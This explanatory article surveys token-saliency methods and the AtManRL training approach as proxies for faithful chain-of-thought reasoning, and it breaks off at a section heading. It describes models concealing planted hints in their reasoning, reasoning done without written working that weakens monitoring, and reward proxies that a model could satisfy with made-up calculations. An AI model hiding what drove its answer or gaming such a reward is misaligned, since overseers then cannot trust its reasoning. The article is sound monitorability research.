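# Token saliency as a proxy for faithful chain-of-thought reasoning, and how to test it

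## What do token saliency and faithful reasoning mean?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Doing so often improves the answer, and people also read this text to learn how the model reached it. The text can only show them this if it is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects what the model did. Faithfulness is hard to observe, so some researchers instead compute token saliency, a score for how much each piece of the reasoning text influences the answer. In *AtManRL*, Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026) trained a model to raise this score as a stand-in for faithfulness, and left it to future work to verify that faithfulness rises too.

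The quality of the stand-in matters because people now rely on reasoning text to oversee AI systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one advanced model monitor another's actions and reasoning text, and that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems in AISI's tests that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, with no written working, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes.

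### From prompt to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. The prompt is the sequence of tokens it receives: the question, plus any instructions and context. From these the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the end of the sequence and starts again. It writes the chain of thought in this way, and then the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, the answer probability is a product over the answer's tokens:

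$$p(A \mid P, C) = \prod_{t} p(a_t \mid P, C, a_{<t})$$

Here $a_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens already written. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8, its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Saliency scores generally measure how this probability, or a related quantity such as its logarithm, depends on a given token.

Tokens influence one another through attention, which the network repeats in each layer. For every position in the sequence, the model computes weights on that position and all earlier ones. The weights add up to one and determine how much information the position takes in from each. When the model produces its answer, it can attend to both the prompt and the reasoning text, so nothing in the design forces the answer to depend on the reasoning.

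The usual training method, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, doesn't directly reward faithful reasoning. The model makes several attempts at a question, a program checks only the final answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) uses arithmetic questions with an added line in which a Stanford professor guesses the result, correctly three times out of four. The reward is one point for the right number. When the professor is right, a model gets the point whether it does the sum or copies the guess, and it gets nothing extra for mentioning the professor.

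### Faithful, plausible and correct

The usual definition of faithfulness comes from the opinion piece *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, uses the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical response uses Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side, 13 cm, and adds the sides to get 30 cm. If the prompt also contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", the model may copy 32 into its last step without saying where the number came from. The answer is then wrong and the reasoning unfaithful, even though five of the six steps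 look fine. Faithfulness is separate from both correctness and plausibility. For example, a model that writes "the prompt gives the total as 32, so I will use that" is wrong but faithful. If a model has memorised this triangle, recalls 30 and writes out the Pythagorean steps anyway, its response is correct and plausible but unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings. If people understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation was faithful, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out tests that rely on the correct answer, because a wrong prediction needs explaining as much as a right one.

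Barez and colleagues use a broader definition, which requires faithful reasoning to be sound by the standards of its subject, causally relevant to the conclusion, and complete in disclosing the relevant causes. By that definition, the model that openly relies on the false total is unfaithful because its arithmetic is wrong. This seems like the wrong result for monitoring, because the person reading wants to see any bad reasoning the model uses.

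If faithful reasoning must be causally relevant to the answer, an accurate description of a model's computation can count as unfaithful. Höth and colleagues treat saliency as a necessary but not sufficient condition for faithfulness. Suppose a model uses Pythagoras' theorem to work out the answer 30 internally before it writes anything, then writes down those same steps. Deleting the steps would not change the answer, so their saliency is close to zero, even though they describe the computation accurately. Barez and colleagues would have to call this text unfaithful, but it would count as faithful under a literal reading of Jacovi and Goldberg's definition. Whether faithful reasoning must be salient therefore depends on the definition, and a low saliency score is a reason to suspect unfaithfulness but does not establish it.

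### Three influences

An attribution method is any procedure that scores how much each part of a model's input influenced its output. In an ordinary classifier, such as a spam filter, the input and output are separate. A language model's reasoning tokens are both, because the model generates each token and then uses it as input for everything that follows, including the answer. An attribution method can therefore score a reasoning token's influence on the answer.

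It is also why people can easily confuse the reasoning's influence on the answer with the prompt's influence on the answer or on the reasoning. The false line in the triangle problem could act in either of the last two ways. The model might attend to the line directly while producing its answer, without using the correct calculation it wrote. Or the line might change the last reasoning step to 32, and the answer might then repeat that step. Jia and colleagues describe faithful reasoning as a path from prompt to chain of thought to answer, and unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut from prompt to answer.

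A saliency score for the reasoning tokens can expose the idle calculation, but it is much less useful for detecting the copied 32. In that case the last step drives the answer, and removing it may well change the result, so the score is high. Finding out where the 32 came from requires measuring the prompt's influence on the reasoning, which the score leaves out. Jia and colleagues make the general point that an answer can depend on a chain of thought that omits important information from the prompt.

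The prompt's influence on the reasoning can be measured. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) removed sentences or steps from the prompt and the reasoning one at a time and recorded how the log probability of each later step changed. Across most of their models and tasks, the prompt's relative influence was high for the opening steps, then fell, then rose again and peaked between halfway and four fifths of the way through. They suspect the model goes back to the question to check an answer it has already reached, but they have not confirmed this.

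Confusing these influences leads to a mistake that Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a model asked to translate "The dog is black" into French writes "Le chien est noir". An attribution for "noir" puts much of the weight on "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one, but its meaning comes from "black" in the prompt. Someone who concludes from these scores that the prompt hardly mattered has misread them.

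Nguyen measured the size of the problem on 120 short factual questions, using a method based on gradients, the rates at which the output changes as the input changes. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. The rest went to the system prompt and formatting tokens. When Nguyen held the model's own tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, about half of the five top-ranked prompt tokens changed. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the 29% can't be assumed to hold for reasoning that is thousands of tokens long. The fallacy still applies to longer reasoning, because the reasoning text could receive a large share of the attribution even if a planted hint entirely determined the answer.

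### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Many papers use "faithfulness" to mean something other than faithful reasoning. Researchers who study attribution often call influence scores faithful when they predict the effects of changing the tokens. "Attribution accuracy" is a clearer name for this. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a fairly exact definition, which requires the scores to predict the effects of a chosen family of interventions within a set tolerance, and the model's training to have included inputs altered in that way.

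The common tests delete tokens. Let $s(x)$ be the probability of the model's output given the full input, and $R$ the set of tokens that the attribution method ranks highest. Two of the standard measures, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, are then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x \text{ without } R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(R \text{ alone}).$$

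Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.90 on the full input, 0.30 after the top tokens are deleted, and 0.85 when only those tokens are left. Comprehensiveness is the drop from deleting the top tokens, here 0.60, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop from keeping only those tokens, here 0.05, and lower is better. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two metrics can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so they measure different aspects of attribution accuracy.

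Both uses of "faithful" trace back to Jacovi and Goldberg, who list deletion among the ways of testing a heat map, a display that colours each input token by its importance. A heat map implies that certain tokens matter, so deleting those tokens is a reasonable check. A chain of thought makes other kinds of claims, such as what a sum comes to or why one option is better than another, and deleting its tokens does not check those. Even so, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg on the model's reasoning process and then measures faithfulness by removing tokens or keeping only the top-ranked ones. Wei and colleagues use both senses in one paper. In the introduction, they ask whether reasoning text represents the model's underlying thought process. In the results section, they report that their attribution scores are more faithful than those of rival methods, meaning that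 removing the tokens their scores pick out does more damage.

In the triangle example, an accurate attribution method would put heavy weight on the step with the copied 32, and deleting that step would confirm the weight. The attribution would be faithful to what the model relied on, but the reasoning text would still conceal the hint. Finding "more faithful" attributions over a chain of thought is therefore not evidence that the chain of thought itself is faithful.

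### What a valid proxy would have to do

A proxy is a quantity that people measure or reward in place of the one they care about. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation can be strictly faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so loses information. They propose grading the degree of faithfulness instead, either for particular inputs or for particular models and tasks. Saliency might serve as a proxy for either grade, and it might also serve as a reward in training.

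Saliency might rank individual traces by faithfulness, where a trace is the chain of thought a model writes in a single run. If so, the higher-scoring of two traces from the same model would usually be the more faithful, and a person monitoring the model could use the scores to decide which traces to rely on.

A saliency score might instead rank models, with a higher average over a set of tasks indicating more faithful reasoning. A score that ranks each model's own traces perfectly could still rank the models in the wrong order, because one model's scores could be higher overall just from how it spreads its attention. Jia and colleagues tried ranking two models this way. They ordered the models by how often the reasoning text acknowledged a planted hint, then checked whether the scores gave the same order. With only two models, a worthless score has an even chance of passing this test.

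The strongest claim is that training a model to raise its saliency score also makes its reasoning more faithful. Anyone who uses the score as a reward assumes this. A correlation among the traces a model writes now is weak evidence for the claim, because training changes which traces the model writes. Training favours whatever raises the reward, and some ways of raising a saliency score don't make the trace a better description of the computation. For instance, if the score is an average over tokens, dropping words that hardly affect the answer can raise it, even though the shorter text discloses nothing new. Testing the claim requires training models with and without the saliency reward and comparing their faithfulness on a test that was not part of the reward.

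## How is a token's influence on the answer measured?

To score a token's influence, researchers either calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the token, or take the token away and see what happens to the answer. Most methods start from the natural logarithm of the probability of the answer the model gave,

$$F = \log p(A \mid P, C),$$

where P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The network does not receive token i as text. It receives an embedding, a list of numbers $e_i$ that represents the token, and F changes smoothly as those numbers change.

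### Gradients

The gradient $\nabla_{e_i} F$ records how fast F changes as each number in the embedding changes. The gradient norm reduces this to one score by taking its length:

$$s_i = \lVert \nabla_{e_i} F \rVert$$

A length is never negative, so a token that makes the answer less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. Gradient times input keeps the sign:

$$s_i = e_i \cdot \nabla_{e_i} F$$

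This is a linear estimate of how much F would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The estimate is good only if F is close to linear over that whole distance, and F usually isn't in a deep network.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Prompting in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Feature Attributions*, applied both formulas to prompts containing worked examples with reasoning. They mainly used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on 50 questions from each of four datasets. On every dataset, the relevant words in the question got lower scores than they did when the examples gave only the answer. The researchers suspect this was because the gradient was spread over a longer text. However, with reasoning in the examples, the scores were more stable when they reworded the question or reran the model. GPT-J was too small to gain much accuracy from chain-of-thought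 prompting, and the different formulas gave significantly different values, so the paper is now mostly of historical interest.

Gradients also become tiny when the model is almost certain of its answer. The network gives each possible next token a raw score, or logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the answer token has probability p, the derivative of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p, which approaches zero as p approaches one. Reasoning models are often this certain because their reasoning tends to state the answer before the model formally gives it. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) found answer-token probabilities of roughly 0.996 to 0.9999 in four small models.

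Mishra scored attention heads, the parallel units that compute attention in each layer, to decide which to delete. In the two smallest models, ranking heads by their effect on the answer tokens gave accuracy 28 and 32 percentage points lower than ranking them by their effect on the reasoning tokens. The results for two larger models were too noisy to be conclusive. Scores for text tokens depend on the same answer probability, so they should have the same problem.

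Integrated gradients partly avoid it by looking at more than one point. The method starts from a baseline input $e'$ that carries little information, moves in a straight line to the real input, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$s_i = (e_i - e'_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{e_i} F\big(e' + \alpha (e - e')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the difference in F between the real input and the baseline. Researchers approximate the integral with a sum. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) uses 20 steps and takes the embedding of the end-of-sequence token as the baseline. The points between the baseline and the real input do not correspond to any text, so the method relies on the network behaving sensibly at those points.

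### Removing and suppressing tokens

Leave-one-out removal needs no calculus. It deletes one token, sentence or step and recomputes the probability of the same answer:

$$s_i = \log p(A \mid P, C) - \log p(A \mid P, C \text{ without } i)$$

If the answer's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, the score is log 3, or about 1.10. Each score takes one forward pass, a single run of the network over the text without generating new text.

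Deleting a token can leave text that the model would rarely have seen in training, such as "5 + 12 + = 30". The answer's probability may then fall because the text is broken, even if the model didn't need the missing token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of methods that delete tokens. The score can also understate how much the model relied on a token, because the model may treat the gap as a typo and fill in the obvious number.

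AtMan, a method that Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) introduced in *ATMAN*, leaves the text intact and reduces the attention that later positions pay to a token. Before the network converts its raw attention scores into weights, AtMan multiplies every score $h_{ji}$ from a position j to token i by a constant:

$$\tilde{h}_{ji} = (1 - f)\, h_{ji}, \qquad f = 0.9$$

The method suppresses a token's raw attention score in every layer and head, then takes the drop in F as the measure of that token's influence. Suppose three tokens have raw scores of 4, 2 and 2 at one position. The first token gets 79% of the attention. Suppression lowers its raw score to 0.4 and its share of the attention to 9%. In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the next word is "fries". Suppressing "burgers" has by far the largest effect.

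Multiplying a token's raw attention scores by 0.1 is gentler than deleting the token, and Deiseroth and colleagues report that masking tokens entirely did not work well in their tests. The text stays grammatical, but the activations are still somewhat unusual. If a raw score is negative, the multiplication raises it towards zero, so the "suppressed" token gets more attention from that position. In AtManRL, Höth and colleagues replace the fixed factor with a learned mask.

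### Redundant statements

Suppose the reasoning in the triangle problem gives the third side as 13 cm in the calculation, in a check and in a summary, and the correct answer has a probability of 0.90 if at least one of these statements remains and 0.10 if none does. Removing any one statement leaves the probability at 0.90, so leave-one-out gives each a score of 0. But removing all three lowers F by log 9, or about 2.20.

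Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by also considering what a unit adds when other units are missing. Let N be the set of n units and v(S) the value of F when only the units in S are present. The Shapley value of unit i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The Shapley value of unit i is the average gain from adding it, taken over every order in which the units could be added. The three statements can be added in six orders. Whichever comes first raises F by 2.20, and the other two add nothing. Each statement comes first in two of the six orders, so each gets one third of the effect, or 0.73. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves the same equal split for any number of duplicates. The proof concerns duplicate solutions sampled from a model, but it relies only on Shapley values giving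 interchangeable items equal credit and adding up to the total.

Gradient methods can disagree in the same way. Let $x_1, x_2, x_3$ represent the three statements, each running from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and let their combined effect be $1 - (1-x_1)(1-x_2)(1-x_3)$, which is 1 whenever at least one statement is fully present. With all three present, the gradient for each is zero, and so is gradient times input. Integrated gradients starting from zero give each statement $\int_0^1 (1-\alpha)^2\, d\alpha = 1/3$. A real network's output may not follow such a simple formula between 0 and 1.

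A leave-one-out score of 0 therefore shows only that the model can do without the token while everything else stays in place. The model may have ignored the token, read it along with two copies, or been able to work out the number again by itself. Showing that the token is unused would at least require removing it together with everything that could replace it. Neither the leave-one-out score nor the Shapley value shows which copy the model read. Even if the model read only the first statement and would have used the others only in its absence, the Shapley value of each would still be one third.

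Redundancy of some kind is very common. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) took correct reasoning traces from four models on two sets of maths problems, cut them off after the first few steps and forced the model to answer. On average, the model could do without the last 61% to 93% of the steps, depending on the model and the problems. One model, QwQ-32B, wrote about 23 steps per grade-school problem but needed an average of only 1.2 to get the right answer. Most leave-one-out scores in such a trace are probably close to zero. However, Zhai and colleagues always kept at least one step, so their figures don't distinguish repetitive traces from questions the model could have answered without written reasoning.

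Shapley values take a lot of computation because the number of subsets doubles with each extra unit. Twenty steps have more than a million subsets, and a long chain of thought has thousands of tokens. *SalaMAnder* (2025) reduces the computation by scoring whole mathematical expressions instead of tokens and by sampling subsets at random. Many subsets contain only fragments of the original reasoning, so unnatural inputs are also a bigger problem than with single deletions.

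AtMan has a remedy that takes less computation. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing one token at a time often fails when the input is redundant, so AtMan can also suppress other tokens whose embeddings are similar enough. This would suppress all three copies of "13", but it might also suppress a 13 that means something else, and it would probably miss a line such as "the square root of 169".

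### Influence through later steps

When leave-one-out removal deletes an early step, it usually leaves the rest of the reasoning unchanged. Suppose the model calculates a triangle's third side once, then writes "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" and gives its answer. Deleting the calculation has almost no effect on the answer, because the model can still copy 30 from the next line. But without the calculation, the model might never have written that line. The score therefore measures only the calculation's direct effect, not its effect through later text.

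AttriCoT, the removal method that Wei and colleagues used to track the prompt's influence, therefore scores every unit's effect on every later unit. It divides the prompt into units $x_s$ and the model's output into units $y_t$, typically sentences or paragraphs, and models the log probability of each output unit as a sum of contributions from earlier ones:

$$\log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier text}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_s \alpha_{s,t}\, I(x_s) + \sum_{\tau < t} \beta_{\tau,t}\, I(y_\tau)$$

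Here I equals 1 if a unit is present and 0 if it is absent, and the coefficients α and β are the influence scores. Each removal takes one forward pass, which gives the log probability of each later unit, averaged over its tokens. Linear regression then fits the coefficients. For a question of 10 sentences and an output of 50 steps, this takes 60 passes.

Wei and colleagues call this a structural causal model, but with the default settings the regression gives the same scores as leave-one-out. It uses one removal for each coefficient, so the fit is exact and each coefficient equals the drop from removing that unit. The three statements of 13 cm would again score 0. A variant that needs more computation also removes randomly chosen pairs, but removing two of the three statements still leaves one, so the scores would stay at 0.

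CAGE, the method of Walker and Ewetz, combines the direct influences into a total. It applies an existing attribution method to each generated token or sentence, sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to one. The results form a matrix A, in which $A_{ij}$ is the share of direct influence on unit i that comes from unit j. Multiplying the shares along each path and adding up the paths gives the total influence:

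$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

In this formula, I is the identity matrix. For the copied 32, the answer might get 0.1 of its influence directly from the false line in the prompt and 0.8 from the last step. If the last step gets 0.9 of its influence from the false line, the line's total influence on the answer is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. Counting only direct influence would give 0.1 and miss most of the false line's effect.

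The scaling makes each unit's incoming influence add up to one even if all the raw scores were close to zero, so noise can look like strong influence. Dropping negative scores also hides any text that made the answer less likely. *DeltaTrace* (2026) keeps the signs. It measures how much the score of the model's response falls when a chosen set of prompt tokens is masked, then divides that fall among the tokens so that the shares add up exactly. But an exact total doesn't guarantee a correct division. In the example of the three statements, giving all 2.20 to one of them would also add up.

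Another way to capture indirect effects is to have the model write the rest of the reasoning again. Wei and colleagues describe two such methods, Thought Branches and a version of Thought Anchors, which regenerate the text from a given step and compare the final answers. The model writes the continuation itself, so it doesn't have to answer from a text with a step missing. If the model writes the missing step again, though, the effect looks small even if the original trace depended on that step. Resampling also takes much more compute, because every comparison requires many full generations. The result describes what the model tends to do across many possible traces, which may differ from what happened in the trace a person is reading.

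### How accurate are the scores?

Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with a version of Thought Anchors on a deletion test similar to comprehensiveness but based on log probability. Both methods remove single sentences, but this version of Thought Anchors measures the change in the model's whole distribution over next tokens. On grade-school maths problems, AttriCoT did 3% to 19% better than the stronger variant of Thought Anchors, depending on the model, and 41% to 131% better than the best results from asking a language model to rank the steps by importance. On a set of logic puzzles, Thought Anchors was slightly ahead for one of the four models.

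The comparison favours AttriCoT because the test measures falls in log probability, which AttriCoT also uses to rank units. Still, the result shows that the effects of removing single units are a reasonable guide to the effect of removing several at once, and that asking a model which steps mattered is a poor guide. Wei and colleagues also tried a low-compute form of attention suppression that acts on only one layer. It scored at most about half as high as AttriCoT, but AtMan acts on every layer and may do better.

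Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five existing attribution methods by deleting prompt sentences in order of their scores. CAGE did better than counting direct influence alone in all 80 comparisons they report in the main text, by an average of 11% on two datasets and 16% on a set of maths problems. They also report an average gain of 40% on coverage, a measure of how evenly influence is shared among the sentences needed to solve the maths problem. I put less weight on that number because a model may well rely on some of the necessary sentences more than others.

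These tests can also reward a method for the wrong reason, as Huang and Chan show. They examined an earlier metric that keeps each word with a probability equal to its saliency score, so a method with higher scores overall keeps more words. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and gradient-based methods about 20, and the random scores came out ahead of those methods on the test of whether the kept words were sufficient. Huang and Chan's correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected fraction π of the words:

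$$\frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here m is the number of words. With this control, the attribution methods beat random scores only when π was above roughly one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the model needs more context to do the task. Their own method had the best average on the test that removes important words, but for one of the two models its score was 0.520, against 0.499 for random scores.

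A different kind of test plants the right answer in advance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, hid a made-up password in a long stretch of unrelated text and asked the model to repeat it. They then measured how much of the total saliency fell on the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question. These are the percentages for a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model:

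| Method | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on every token | 8.20 | 0.82 |
| Gradient norm | 9.35 | 1.43 |
| Gradient times input | 10.27 | 1.45 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 16.73 | 3.81 |
| AtMan | 18.88 | 2.83 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 38.89 | 15.44 |

At 10,000 tokens, AtMan put 97% of its weight on irrelevant text. The share on relevant tokens fell partly because they made up a tenth as much of the longer input. AtMan gave them 2.3 times the weight they would get under equal weighting at 1,000 tokens and 3.5 times at 10,000, so it did not get worse at telling relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. But small errors on thousands of tokens add up, which matters for any score that sums over a long chain of thought.

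Attention Bias Optimization is Zhang and colleagues' own method. It learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer more likely, with a penalty for boosting too many. It did best in the test, but it measures how a token could affect the answer if given more attention, which may differ from the effect the token actually had. The test covers only fact lookup and assumes that the surrounding text has no effect on the answer. In a chain of thought, it is much harder to know in advance which tokens are irrelevant.

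Much of the misplaced weight fell on common function words, punctuation and breaks between sentences or paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues treat such scores as errors, caused by confusing tokens that attract attention with tokens that affect the output. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with high scores concentrated on whitespace, delimiters and the question. Indentation tokens were in the top 5% of scores 29.5% of the time. But it links these scores to evidence that models can compute at filler tokens. If that is right, a high score on a line break could be accurate, even though a reader learns nothing about the reasoning from it.

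## What happens when a model is trained to raise saliency?

AtManRL is the most direct attempt to make reasoning faithful by rewarding saliency. Höth and colleagues posted a first version in April 2026 and later revised it with new models, a stronger comparison and a first measurement of faithfulness.

### How AtManRL scores a trace

AtMan suppresses one token at a time by a fixed factor. AtManRL suppresses all the reasoning tokens at once and then learns which ones the answer needs back. It adds a number $m_i$, the mask value, to the raw attention scores for each reasoning token i:

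$$\tilde{h}_{ji} = h_{ji} + m_i, \qquad m_i = -0.4 \text{ at the start}$$

An attention weight is proportional to the exponential of its raw score, so subtracting 0.4 from the score multiplies the weight by about 0.67 before the network rescales the weights to add up to one. A position that had half its attention on the reasoning would now have 40% there. Unlike AtMan's multiplication, subtraction also lowers raw scores that are already negative.

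Suppressing the reasoning usually makes the answer less probable. AtManRL then adjusts the mask for 200 steps to restore the answer's probability. Mask values move towards zero for tokens that help restore it and stay near −0.4 for tokens that make no difference. Averaging the mask values gives the trace a single score.

Suppressing everything first should help with redundant statements, such as the three that give the third side as 13 cm. AtManRL weakens all three together, so the answer's probability can fall, and restoring any of them helps raise it again. But the suppression is mild. If the model is almost certain of its answer, as reasoning models often are, the probability may hardly fall, leaving almost nothing for the mask to restore.

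### Adding the score to the reward

AtManRL adds the saliency score to an outcome reward and trains the model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. For each question q, the model writes a group of G responses, and each response $o_i$ gets a reward $r_i$. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

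$A_i$ is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It does so by maximizing

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}, \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i \mid q)}.$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Clipping the ratio limits how much one update can change the model, and the last term penalizes drift from a reference model.

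Suppose a model writes four responses to an easy question and all four are correct. With the outcome reward alone, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. If saliency scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 are added to the rewards, the advantages become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. They would be the same if the four scores were a hundred times closer together, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. On questions that the model already answers reliably, training therefore reinforces the reasoning with above-average saliency, and tiny differences in the score can count as much as large ones.

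### Is the printed reward the wrong way round?

The intuition that Höth and colleagues give for the reward is that a trace should earn more when the answer needs more of its tokens. The formula in the first version appears to do the opposite. It divides each mask value by its starting value and averages over the T reasoning tokens:

$$R_{\text{saliency}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \frac{m_i}{-0.4}$$

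A token still fully suppressed contributes −0.4/−0.4 = 1, and a fully restored token contributes 0. The average is therefore the share of tokens that the answer did not depend on. The table compares this average with one minus the average, which would match the intuition.

| Trace | As printed | One minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, 30 restored | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 100 tokens, 70 restored | 0.30 | 0.70 |
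| 50 tokens, 30 restored | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The last row shows the first trace with 50 unneeded tokens removed. The reward as printed falls from 0.70 to 0.40, so training would favour padding. If the direction is reversed, the reward rises from 0.30 to 0.60, and training would favour cutting the padding.

This is probably a mistake in the printed formula, not in the training. The trained models wrote much shorter reasoning, which we would expect if they were trained with the reversed formula but not with the printed one. The abstract of the revised version doesn't give a formula, but it reports that training made answers more sensitive to errors in the reasoning. Rewarding unneeded tokens should have made them less sensitive. Only the training code could settle the question. Anyone who uses the printed formula would be training a model to write reasoning that its answers don't depend on.

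### Shorter reasoning, similar accuracy

In the first version, Höth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The reasoning was 44% shorter than the baseline's on GSM8K and 46% shorter on MMLU, with nearly the same accuracy. Numbers and symbols made up more of the text.

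They did not measure faithfulness, and two different changes would fit these results. The model may have kept the same working and dropped filler such as "let's think about this carefully", in which case the trace would disclose as much as before in fewer words. Or it may have dropped text that matters to a reader but does not affect the answer. A remark that the professor's guess in the prompt looks about right could be an example. If the model can take the guess straight from the prompt, deleting the remark would not lower accuracy and would raise the average saliency of the remaining text.

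Penalizing length is a simpler way to get shorter reasoning with more numbers in it. The first version compares AtManRL with only one baseline, so it can't show that the saliency score contributed anything a length penalty would not have.

### Does anything remain after controlling for length?

Höth and colleagues address this problem in the revised version, where they write that both saliency and faithfulness depend strongly on the length of the trace. Length affects saliency because a long trace often repeats its results, as the truncation experiments of Zhai and colleagues suggest, so the model can ignore or correct an error in one step. A short trace gives the model fewer chances to recover, so a model can appear to rely more on its trace just because it writes less.

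To separate the two effects, they trained a series of baselines with length penalties of different strengths. Each baseline gives a length and a test score, and together these points form a curve that shows what a length penalty can achieve by itself. AtManRL's score should be compared with the score on this curve at the same length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalized models score 44% at 100 tokens and 48% at 140, and AtManRL scores 50% at 120. The curve passes through about 46% at 120 tokens, so 4 points of AtManRL's score are not due to length. Comparing AtManRL with an unpenalized model that writes 200 tokens and scores 35% would show a gain of 15 points, about 11 of them from shortening.

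Höth and colleagues made this comparison with Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-3B and Granite-3.3-2B. They kept GSM8K and MMLU and added ProofWriter, which requires deductions from stated facts and rules, and QuestBench, which tests whether a model can identify the information missing from a problem. AtManRL scored 3.9 to 4.0 percentage points above the length-penalty curve on mistake injection, which measures how often the answer changes after an error is inserted into the reasoning. It scored 5.7 to 7.7 points above the curve on hint verbalization, which measures how often the reasoning mentions using a planted hint. Its accuracy matched that of baselines with similar lengths.

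The gain on mistake injection shows that the training did more than exploit the mask. The reward came from small changes to attention, while the test changes the text itself, so the reward could easily have risen without a gain on the test. But both measure how much the reasoning influences the answer. Höth and colleagues use the test as their measure of saliency, and it does not directly show whether the reasoning accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

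Hint verbalization does bear on faithfulness, and hints were not part of the reward. The gain of 5.7 to 7.7 points is therefore the best evidence so far that training for saliency can also raise faithfulness. A plausible explanation is that when a hint determines the answer, writing "the professor says 32" moves some of the hint's influence into the reasoning text, where the saliency score can detect it. But a made-up calculation ending in 32 would do this just as well. The reward does not favour the honest version, so the gain may depend on which of the two a model tends to write by default.

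The size of the gain is also hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give how often the baselines admitted to using hints. A rise from 10% to 17% would leave most hint use hidden, while a rise from 90% to 97% would eliminate most of the hidden use that remained. The models have two to four billion parameters, far fewer than the models whose reasoning people most want to monitor. A length penalty controls only for length, so models trained with it may still differ from AtManRL models in other ways, such as how much of their text is calculation.

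The revision improves the method in two other ways. First, it describes the mask as finding the tokens needed to recover the model's own answer, rather than tokens crucial for correct answers. This makes more sense when the model is wrong, because the aim is then to explain the answer it gave. Second, the revision uses GRPO with "decoupled advantages", which normally means standardizing each reward separately before combining them. Otherwise, in a group with both right and wrong answers, the one-point gap in the outcome reward would outweigh differences in saliency.

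### Rewarding dependence on the whole trace

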